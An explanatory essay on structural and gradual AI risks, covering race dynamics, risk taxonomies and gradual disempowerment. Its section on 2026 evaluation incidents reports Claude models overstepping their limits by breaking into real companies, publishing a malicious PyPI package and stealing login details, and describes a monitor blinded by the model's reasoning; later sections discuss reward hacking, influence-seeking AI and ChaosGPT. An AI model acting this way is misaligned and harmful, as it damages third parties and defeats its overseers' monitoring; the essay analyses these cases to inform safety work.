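Structural causes work in two directions. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, as railways may have done before the First World War. Because railway timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran exactly as intended, but some historians think the timetables helped turn a crisis into a war, though others disagree. Existing pressures also affect how people build and use AI, as they did at Uber.

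### Why better sensors could reward striking first

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to hit back after an attack. States therefore hide some of their weapons, for example on submarines. AI could make hidden weapons easier to find by searching satellite images and sonar recordings for patterns that human analysts miss. A state might then be able to destroy most of its rival's missiles and the command posts that control them before the rival could respond.

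Suppose two states are in a crisis and neither wants a war. Each government would lose 100 points if its rival struck first, and nothing if peace held. While both sides' weapons are well hidden, a government that struck first would lose 95 points, because its rival would retaliate with nearly everything it had. Striking first would therefore be better only if the government was more than 95% sure that its rival was about to attack. If better sensors reduced the loss from striking first to 40 points, it would need to be only a little more than 40% sure. Each government knows that the same is true of its rival, so each has more reason to expect an attack.

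Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that AI would have made the war that followed more likely, even if no AI weapons were used in it. They describe a similar danger in cyberspace, where states already feel pressure to break into one another's networks before a crisis begins.

They also say it is not yet clear whether the nuclear scenario is plausible. One good reason for doubt is that an attacker would have to find almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons. If the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each of 12 missile submarines at sea, the chance of finding all 12 is only about 28%, and one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. But this calculation assumes that the searches are independent, and a method that finds one submarine would probably find others. Governments may also act out of fear, since they can't be sure how good their rivals' sensors are.

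A government that expects to have only minutes to respond to an attack may let machines retaliate automatically. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, worry that an AI in Petrov's place might have started a war. If both sides had automated their responses, one error could lead to a "flash war" that escalated before anyone understood what was happening. They compare this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes, although the market soon recovered and cities destroyed in a war would not.

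Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. If its adversaries take the same view, each side's restraint depends on what it believes about the other.

### A race between careful companies

The same problem can arise between companies. For example, companies A and B might both be about to release a new AI system, and each can either test it fully or cut the tests short. If they make the same choice, they share the market and earn 5 points each. If only one cuts its tests, it releases first and earns 7, while the other earns 1. Each company that cuts its tests also creates a risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, which reduces each company's expected earnings by 3 points.

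| | B tests fully | B cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| **A cuts its tests** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If company A knows that B will test fully, A does best by testing fully too, because 5 is better than 4. If A knows that B will cut its tests, A does better by cutting too, because −1 is better than −2. A will therefore cut its tests if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. Both companies can end up with −1, even though neither is greedy and both would have preferred to test fully and get 5 each.

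The race is harder to stop if releasing first is worth more. If the company that cut its tests alone earned 9 points instead of 7, it would finish with 6, so cutting would be the better choice even if its rival was certain to test fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring each company that the other will test fully would no longer be enough, but a fine of 2 points for cutting tests would make full testing the better choice whatever the other company did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that countries often deal with such problems through regulation and legal liability, whereas states have no authority above them that could fine them for racing.

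Replacing A's chief executive with somebody more cautious would have a limited effect. Company A would test fully, lose most of its customers to B and perhaps go out of business. If ten companies were competing, one cautious company would remove only about a tenth of the danger. The table also omits the harm an accident would do to everyone else, so two companies that were satisfied with their choices might still be taking risks that the public would not accept.

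Hendrycks and colleagues give some evidence that executives feel this pressure. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a race was starting that day. Another executive wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later. Within weeks, the search engine's chatbot was threatening users. These remarks show that Microsoft was in a hurry, but they don't show how much testing it would have done without competitors.

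Military races can lead people to accept much greater risks. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who see a 10% chance that a new weapon will cause human extinction and a 99% chance of losing a war without it. Even if the weapon made victory certain, building it would make sense only to a leader who thought extinction less than about ten times as bad as defeat. Few people would calmly make that judgment, since extinction would also kill everyone in countries that had no part in the war, but a leader who expects defeat to destroy the nation may not be thinking calmly.

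A race between developers can cause an existential catastrophe indirectly, by leading somebody to release a system that escapes control or by letting a terrorist get hold of a dangerous model. Some researchers also worry that competition could gradually lead people to hand over more and more of their decisions to AI, without any sudden failure.

### How much does "structural" explain?

Almost every harm has a structural cause if one looks far enough back, so structural risk is hard to use as a category. The post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by Jess Whittlestone, recommends treating structure as a way of looking at any risk. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much a given risk would fall if people's incentives changed than to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural.

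One of the post's authors later had doubts about even this more modest use, and wrote in a comment that the concept mostly adds confusing abstraction, because things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of these. Calling a risk structural when it is "mostly" about incentives does not help much if nobody knows how to measure how much of the risk comes from incentives.

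The Uber crash is such a mixture. The engineers were under pressure, but they also made a bad decision, and the backup driver had been looking at a phone. A single manager who insisted on leaving the brake enabled might have saved the victim, so the crash does not clearly pass Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own test. The pressure was still real, and it might have led to a different crash later.

The AI researcher David Krueger has the opposite complaint, that people use the idea of structural risk too little. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he objects that "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unforeseeable, which excuses developers who should have known better. He also objects that "misuse" suggests someone who sets out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. Krueger expects the danger to come mainly from somewhat selfish people who accept some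 risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. On this view, most existential risk from AI is structural, much like climate change.

Several researchers replied that an accident can be somebody's fault. John Wentworth associates the word "accident" with painfully obvious risks that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can sound as if no particular company did anything wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point but worried that "accident" would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

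Steven Byrnes defended the distinction between accident and misuse because it prevents a common misunderstanding. When newcomers hear that AI might kill everyone, many assume, even after repeated explanations, that someone will have ordered it to. They need a way to talk about a catastrophe that the system's makers did not want. But Byrnes also gave a good example of a catastrophe that is neither accident nor misuse. Two countries at war each order an AGI to help them win. Both systems do as their generals ask, and between them they kill everyone, including people in neutral countries, though neither government wanted human extinction.

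Rob Bensinger considered a would-be dictator whose AI turns out to be misaligned and takes over instead. Bensinger would count this as an accident, because the dictator's plans don't affect the outcome. That is a reasonable description of the outcome, but it leaves out that stopping the dictator would have prevented the takeover just as well as fixing the AI.

Much of this argument is about what the words suggest, and more precise terms would settle some of it. A comment on the *Clarifications* post borrows a scale from law, which runs from intended harm, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to an accident that nobody could have expected. On this scale, a company that releases a system despite knowing there is a 5% chance of disaster is reckless. The scale helps in deciding how much to blame the company, but is less useful for predicting whether another company will do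 the same.

### The Claude break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, and a wider scan of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

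All four cases happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real website and broke in. It took login details and got access to several hundred rows of real data. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

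An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It had spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and had wrongly concluded that the network was a complete replica. It stopped when it later realised its mistake, but this may have been luck, since the model usually carried on with the attack when Anthropic re-ran the episode. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

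The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. In the fictional company's files, the model found instructions telling new employees to install a software package that did not exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software. To open an account it needed an email address, and most of those required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, failed, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI did not block. The package was online for less than an hour, during which 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database.

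#### Three possible causes

The open internet connection is the simplest explanation for the four break-ins. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. This is hard to dispute, because the models did not have to break through anything to get out. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened.

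In July Anthropic therefore judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. By 9 September the company had changed its mind and described the behaviour as misaligned, because the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

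The main evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through the episode and changed what it saw. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it did not behave much differently and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to identify the outputs as coming from a real system. Opus 4.7 seemed to have a different problem. It had identified its target as real, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

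Newer models do better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so we may not learn much from this result about how they would behave on the real internet.

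Competitive pressure is the hardest of the three to establish. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them for flaws that reward cheating. Anthropic suspects that these flaws contributed to the models' behaviour. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that taught it to respect limits. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Employees found the version without this training much more usable, and Anthropic released it. In September the company said that leaving out the training was a mistake and had probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

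Anthropic does not name competition as a cause of the break-ins. A company that feared losing customers to a rival might make choices like these, but a company without rivals would also want its product to be usable. Some of Anthropic's decisions that spring also suggest that competition was not the cause. It stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams paused most new features. Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, especially those built by other companies. The evidence that training was hasty is stronger than the evidence that competition caused the haste.

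The Next Web had already reported breaches at three laboratories that involved a single vendor. Its article *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in a different part of the structure, the supply chain for evaluations. If several developers depend on one supplier, a single mistake can affect them all, however careful each developer is with its own systems.

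#### What would have prevented the harm?

| Change | Who could have made it | Probable effect on the break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Seal the exercises off from the internet | Irregular and Anthropic | Prevents all four |
| State which systems the model may attack | Anthropic | Probably prevents most of them |
| Monitor runs live and block dangerous actions | Anthropic and Irregular | Stops them early |
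| Train models to accept failure and respect limits | Anthropic | Makes them less likely |
| Reduce the pressure on all developers to move fast | Governments and developers together | Unclear |

Sealing the exercises was the easiest and most certain remedy, so the misconfiguration is the most useful cause to name for preventing a repeat of the incident. It is a less complete answer for more capable models. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment by using a previously unknown flaw. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. In these cases the model's own behaviour matters much more.

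Monitoring has a similar limit. Anthropic says its new live monitors catch this behaviour reliably. But another new monitor it tested, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A fault in the model had weakened a safeguard meant to catch such faults, so the layers of defence were less independent than they seemed.

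### A stolen model and a destructive one

Suppose a company in a close race with its competitors cuts spending on computer security, and a gang steals its most capable model and uses it to shut down a power grid. The attack is plainly malicious use, but the gang could not have carried it out without the company's carelessness, which competition had encouraged. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which a race leads to poor security, which allows a model to leak and be misused. The police could act against the gang, the company could protect its model, and a regulator could require the company's rivals to pay for the same protection, so that good security put no company at a disadvantage.

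Someone could deliberately build an AI agent to destroy humanity. In 2023, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project called ChaosGPT told an agent to do roughly that. The agent collected information on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but wasn't capable of anything worse. A far more capable version might copy itself across the internet until no one, including its maker, could stop it.

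This would be both malicious use and loss of control. The system would be misaligned with the company that trained the underlying model, but not with the person who gave it the goal. As with a coup, an AI that did exactly what its users wanted would make this catastrophe easier to cause. Refusals, restricted access and ways to shut down computers that the agent had taken over would do more to prevent it.

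### Four causes or three kinds of risk

Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic risks from AI into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and "rogue AIs", which are systems that people can't control. These correspond respectively to intentional, structural, accidental and internal causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses three categories, one of which is also malicious use. Its "malfunctions" category includes both unreliable systems and loss of control. Its "systemic risks", which the law blog Inside Privacy summarises as broader harms to society, cover effects on jobs and human autonomy.

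The table shows roughly where several examples belong in each scheme.

| Example | Hendrycks and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses AI to design a virus | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Two companies cut their safety tests | AI race | No risk category of its own |
| Claude models break into real companies | Organisational risks and rogue AIs | Malfunctions |
| A misaligned system takes over | Rogue AIs | Malfunctions |
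| AI puts millions of people out of work | AI race | Systemic risks |

Here, "systemic" describes a kind of harm, such as mass unemployment, whatever its cause, while "structural" describes a kind of cause, which can lead to many kinds of harm, including a car crash. In Bengio and colleagues' scheme, it is therefore clear where to put some of the ways AI changes society, but less clear where to put the ways competition changes AI. Their new edition concentrates on risks that arise from the most capable systems, so its scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

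The schemes differ partly because they serve different purposes. Bengio and colleagues summarise evidence for governments and make no specific policy recommendations, so it helps to group harms that the same experts study. A labour ministry can turn to the chapter on jobs without deciding whether competition or technical progress is to blame. Hendrycks and colleagues want to identify sources of risk that people can do something about, and it helps to separate an organisation's mistakes from a model's behaviour. In the Claude case, doing so identifies both the open connection and the training as sources of risk.

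Neither scheme shows how to divide the total risk among its causes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover. Solving the control problem would remove all of it, while ending the race would remove 6 percentage points, because developers would have time to find and fix most of the dangerous faults. The two causes then seem to account for 16 points of a 10-point risk. Some takeovers need both a faulty system and a developer too rushed to notice the fault, so removing either would prevent them, and adding the two figures counts them twice. Carlsmith's six-step estimate has the same overlap, because it includes the incentives to deploy AI among the conditions for losing control.

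Sorting risks by cause is still a good way to find out who can act and at which point. An engineer can seal a test environment this week, a laboratory can change how it trains its next model, and a government can make rules that apply to every laboratory. They can all start without agreeing on which cause matters most.

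## How gradual change could end in existential catastrophe

Lost jobs, false news stories and intrusive surveillance are serious harms that could contribute to an existential catastrophe, though none of them comes close to ending humanity by itself. They might leave societies less able to survive another disaster, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Even without such a disaster, they might add up until people permanently lost their influence over the economy, culture and the state.

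### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

An earthquake in an empty desert kills nobody. In a city, the death toll depends on how close people live to the fault and how well their buildings stand up to shaking. Disaster researchers have long thought about earthquakes in this way, and Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, extended the idea to the end of humanity:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

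Here the earthquake is the hazard, a badly built house is the vulnerability, and building on a fault creates the exposure. Nobody can measure these three quantities for existential risk, so the formula is not much use for calculation. But it shows that people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard, by strengthening the house or moving it.

Societies acquire their weaknesses in different ways. Some exist because nobody has acted, and Liu and colleagues give the lack of an asteroid defence as an example. People build others, such as centralised electricity grids, which a solar flare could knock out. A few are deliberate, as when an intelligence service keeps a flaw in critical software secret so that it can attack a rival later. AI could easily create more weaknesses. If every hospital in a country relied on the same AI model to order its medicines, for example, one fault could empty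 all their shelves in the same week.

AI can also reduce one danger while increasing another. A surveillance system that catches somebody engineering a virus could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. Liu and colleagues worry that a simple technical fix may give politicians an excuse to delay harder reforms.

Some hazards would be so large that preparation would hardly matter. Liu and colleagues' example is a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes this part of space uninhabitable. A superintelligence that could defeat any human resistance would come close to this, so people who expect one soon have good reason to concentrate on the hazard itself. The harm from smaller hazards depends much more on the society they hit.

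### A risk factor in numbers

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of a risk factor. It is a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself, but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the fighting, but the war might push governments to develop far more dangerous weapons.

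Some invented numbers show how much a risk factor can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic starts this century, a 20% chance that the response fails to contain it if it starts, and a 5% chance that humanity never recovers if the response fails. Now suppose that AI has filled the internet with convincing but false medical advice, and that health ministries have replaced many experienced staff with software that fails in the crisis. If these changes double the last two probabilities, the overall chance of a pandemic from which humanity never recovers rises from 0.1% to 0.4%.

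| | Strong institutions | Weakened institutions |
|---|---|---|
| The pandemic starts | 10% | 10% |
| It escapes the response | 20% | 40% |
| The damage prevents recovery | 5% | 10% |
| All three happen | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The pandemic is no more likely to start, but the existential risk from it has quadrupled, from 0.1% to 0.4%. Halving the chance that it starts would lower the risk only to 0.2%, still twice the original figure. Weak institutions would also make other disasters harder to handle. If five independent disasters each carried the same risk as the pandemic, their combined existential risk would rise from about 0.5% to about 2%.

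AI could also lower the risk. If it helped scientists design a vaccine within weeks, and this cut the original chance of escape from 20% to 10%, the total would fall to 0.05%. Anyone who calls AI a risk factor therefore needs to show that it weakens the response to disasters more than it strengthens it.

### From a news feed to a nuclear war

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways that AI well short of AGI might increase existential risk. Most involve AI's effects on information or on power relations among states, companies and citizens.

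| What AI contributes to | What it could make more likely | How |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | Nuclear war, engineered diseases, uncontrolled AGI | Governments seek more dangerous weapons and neglect safety |
| False and divisive content online | A badly handled pandemic or climate crisis | People reject vaccines, or cannot agree on a policy |
| Cyberattacks between states | Nuclear war | One side learns more about the other's forces and is more tempted to strike first |
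| The power of technology companies | A weak response to many dangers | Lobbying makes it harder to pass laws |
| Mass surveillance | A lasting tyranny | The government finds its opponents before they can organise |

The evidence is strongest for the early steps of each path. Social media algorithms promote content that makes people angry, and misinformation about vaccines spread widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is much less certain that such effects would determine whether humanity survived a worse crisis. Technology companies can also put real pressure on governments. When the Australian government proposed a law in February 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, and Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site. But the two sides then reached an agreement, so the government was not powerless.

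Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present all this as a hypothesis. They deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, so we can't tell from their paths whether AI increases existential risk overall. Surveillance is the exception to the general pattern, because it might support a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe even without a war or a virus.

### Slow damage, sudden collapse

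Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, thinks this leaves out catastrophes that develop gradually. A *decisive* AI risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

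Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Governments watch everyone, and few people trust them. Then AI-driven cyberattacks black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people already primed by disinformation blame one another. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

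This story ends as suddenly as any takeover, but it is accumulative because the same blackout might have been survivable in 2025, when people trusted their governments more and had more reason to help each other.

One objection is that humanity has recovered from every past collapse of civilisation. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a failure in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 showed. This explains how the damage could spread, but not why recovery would be impossible. The pandemic disrupted almost every country, and almost every country then recovered. For the collapse to be existential, something else would have to prevent recovery, such as a war that kills nearly everyone or a regime that survivors can't remove.

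People also tend to react before damage accumulates this far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios count only the feedback that makes things worse. When a technology threatens people's livelihoods, they organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same to threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data.

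Jedlička is right that people in these scenarios are oddly passive, though in one of Kasirzadeh's examples, citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. The machine-breakers offer little reassurance either, since, as Jedlička notes, their direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička expects resistance to AI to cause serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. That conflict could correct the course of events, but it could also become a risk factor itself.

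Gradual damage from AI is more likely to end in collapse if it also reduces a society's ability to repair itself. Suppose that AI adds 3 points of damage a year, that society repairs a tenth of the accumulated damage each year, and that it collapses at 50 points. The damage levels off at 30 points, where the society repairs 3 points a year, so it does not collapse. But if distrust and unemployment cut the repair rate to a twentieth, the damage rises towards 60 points, and the society collapses when the damage reaches 50. A strong press, independent courts and competent officials help a society repair damage, so with them the same yearly harm from AI could cause a bad few decades instead of a collapse.

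### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future if people and organisations simply kept choosing AI whenever it did a job better or more cheaply than a person. People would lose influence through millions of such choices, most of them sensible on their own. This would not require a blackout, a coup or an AI that seeks power.

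Their argument begins with why institutions serve people. Voters can remove a government, and customers can boycott a company. But institutions also look after people because they need them. Someone who buys a cup of coffee relies on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who work for wages, and pays with wages of their own. Wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it, so the economy has to respond to what people want.

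A government likewise needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. This gave many governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs policemen who will follow orders. Culture depends on people too, since an idea that ruins everyone who adopts it tends to disappear along with them. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that this dependence has set some limits. Societies have still produced slavery and genocide while depending entirely on human labour.

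Their best evidence for this is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. Such states often respond less to what their citizens want. Norway is an exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Pensioners also do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Rights can therefore outlast the need that helped to create them, though pensioners may benefit from living among workers who expect to retire one day.

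#### Why AI could remove the need

Older machines replaced people at particular tasks, and people could move to other tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. AI may eventually do both, along with any new work people turn to. People might not get much warning from changes in wages, because they can earn more for a while by doing the tasks that machines can't yet do. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

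People might become richer while losing influence. Suppose that people direct 80 of the 100 units of spending in an economy. After years of rapid growth, they direct 160 units out of 3,200. They can buy twice as much as before, but their share of spending has fallen from 80% to 5%, and most of the economy now does things that no person asked for. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment.

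*Absolute* disempowerment would be much worse. Machines need land, energy and raw materials, and if they can make more profitable use of these than people can, prices might rise until many people could not afford food or shelter. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents this path as a flowchart in which AI becomes widespread, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. It recommends managing much of the risk downstream of the technology, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

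#### Why people might keep going

A company that has a person check each decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. A country that keeps human officers in charge of every weapon may fear one that has automated its army. The pressure to automate can also start before AI is good enough to do the work. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer of them will train as translators, and the resulting shortage will make AI translation more attractive.

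A healthy institution may not be able to rescue a failing one. If people lost their wages, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". The companies would also have the money and motive to influence the government, much as the tobacco industry spent decades influencing politicians and public opinion.

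Their co-author David Duvenaud takes this further in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He says people who can't contribute economically would have only activism left, and democracies might face millions of unemployed citizens demanding a larger share of what AI produces. Governments that restricted civil liberties could then have an advantage over those that did not. This is possible, but repression also has drawbacks, and a government that could afford to pay its citizens well might find that easier.

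#### Why the loss might be permanent

Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to shoot, and a population can revolt. These forms of resistance work better when the people in charge need others to cooperate. Once AI does the work and guards the buildings, a strike may cause no disruption, and a government with good enough surveillance may stop a revolt before it starts.

Paul Christiano described the same difficulty on the podcast AXRP (2021). Once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could also stop them from taking it back. The practical problem might come long before there were 100 billion of them. For example, a tax office that dismissed its inspectors twenty years ago couldn't quickly go back to using human staff.

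Permanence is the least supported step in the argument. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect that people would find it hard to regain their influence, but it could stay hard for a century and still be possible. Some societies might also keep people in charge, since Jedlička expects the European Union, the United States and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such societies would fall behind economically and lose influence to the others. The outcome for humanity would then depend on whether a society that limited AI could still defend itself.

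### Christiano's slow failure

Christiano had described a slow catastrophe several years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning, he points out, works best on goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can try thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to train an AI to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because nobody can easily score the answer.

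Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce reported crime. At first the system sends patrols to the right streets and crime falls. Later it lowers the figures further by discouraging victims from making complaints. Officials notice and choose a better measure, but the system eventually gets round that too. As AI takes over more of society, people depend on other AI systems to spot such problems, and those systems also pursue something measurable. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", profits and reported happiness go up while people understand less and less of what is going on.

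Gradual change could also end in a sudden catastrophe, which Christiano calls "going out with a bang". Some AI systems might learn to seek influence, because scoring well in training would serve that goal. They would behave usefully for years. Then a war or a major cyberattack might disrupt society so badly that people could no longer recover from a simultaneous failure of many automated systems, and the influence-seeking systems would have no more reason to cooperate.

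In both of Christiano's endings, AI systems pursue something other than what people wanted, which is where he differs most from Kulveit and colleagues. Christiano's police AI hides crimes because it has the wrong objective. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the AI could do exactly what the police force asks and there would still be a problem, because a force with no human officers no longer needs the goodwill of the people it polices. Better training might solve the first problem, but it would do little to solve the second.

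Experiments so far bear more on Christiano's version. For example, later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more strongly with their grader, which is close to the behaviour Christiano feared. No comparable experiment has tested how a government changes when it no longer needs its citizens.

Christiano also anticipated the objection that people would correct the problem. He replied that some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind the others economically and militarily. Fixing small failures promptly might even prevent the medium-sized ones that would have frightened people into a larger effort. This argument is awkward because both failures and successful repairs can count as bad signs. Repairs are only worrying if they hide a fault that is still growing, and that would need separate evidence.

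### Shareholders, presidents and kings

Tom Davidson, the lead author of the work on AI-enabled coups, set out several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Davidson describes the notes as rough, but they led to a useful exchange with Jan Kulveit in the comments.

Davidson points out that people who lose their wages can still own assets. If AI systems earn no wages, the income they generate goes to their human owners. People could have AI invest their savings, and governments could tax AI and distribute the revenue. On this view, the economy would keep serving human customers because humans would still have nearly all the money.

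Kulveit replied that shares have value only while the state enforces the owner's rights, so this solution also relies on the state. It is also hard to own the right things during an upheaval. England's landed aristocracy, for example, began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Another commenter, answering on Kulveit's behalf, added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in August 2025, largely because of laws meant to protect them. That barrier may not last, as Anthropic has since filed an S-1, the form US companies use to register shares for public sale.

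Ownership seems likely to protect people who own a great deal, but it does much less for a family whose only valuable asset is its ability to work. Davidson accepts this, and says the argument points strongly towards a concentration of economic power, but not towards the disempowerment of everybody.

#### Would leaders lose power too?

Davidson finds it hard to see how the presidents and chief executives at the top could lose control if their AI did what they wanted, because they are few enough to negotiate with each other and would have strong reasons to do so.

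Kulveit answered that formal power often stops being real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends them. This example may support Davidson, however. Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their power smoothly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs knew this. If leaders lost power to AI in the same way, it would look more like a takeover than a gradual drift.

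Kulveit had a better point about whose orders a government's AI would follow. If it served the institution, ministers might end up signing whatever it put in front of them. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship. Davidson asked why ministers in the first case would not notice and change the system's goals. They probably could at an early stage, but later they might need the same system to explain what to change.

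#### An AI on everyone's side

AI could also help people keep their influence. Someone who can't follow a 4,000-page tax law could have an AI read it, explain what it would cost their family and argue for a change. Davidson expects truthful AI to warn leaders and voters before they give up too much. Kulveit and colleagues also like the idea, and their proposed remedies include AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests and keep up with faster competitors.

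Companies would have to sell such an assistant, and people would have to want it. Davidson, making the strongest opposing case, imagines companies that sell flattering AI because customers prefer it. In this scenario, people who use truthful AI warn everyone else, who take the warnings as an insult. Culture can also change what people want, so customers with plenty of money might willingly spend it on things that reduce their own influence. Davidson found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely. Companies need AI to be truthful wherever somebody can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to subjects where nobody can.

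Davidson also disputes that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. A good doctor makes decisions that patients could not make for themselves, and an AI that served people well might run a country better than people do. Kulveit and colleagues would object that humanity loses something enormous if it can no longer choose its own future, even if everyone is comfortable. Evidence about AI will not settle whether a pleasant life without any control counts as an existential catastrophe, because the answer depends on what one thinks humanity's potential consists of.

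Overall, Davidson guesses that catastrophes in which everyone loses power to well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This seems reasonable, but a few owners could keep their power while everyone else lost theirs for good, and that could also be an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues may therefore have found a realistic way for most people to lose control, even if they are wrong that the people at the top would lose it too.

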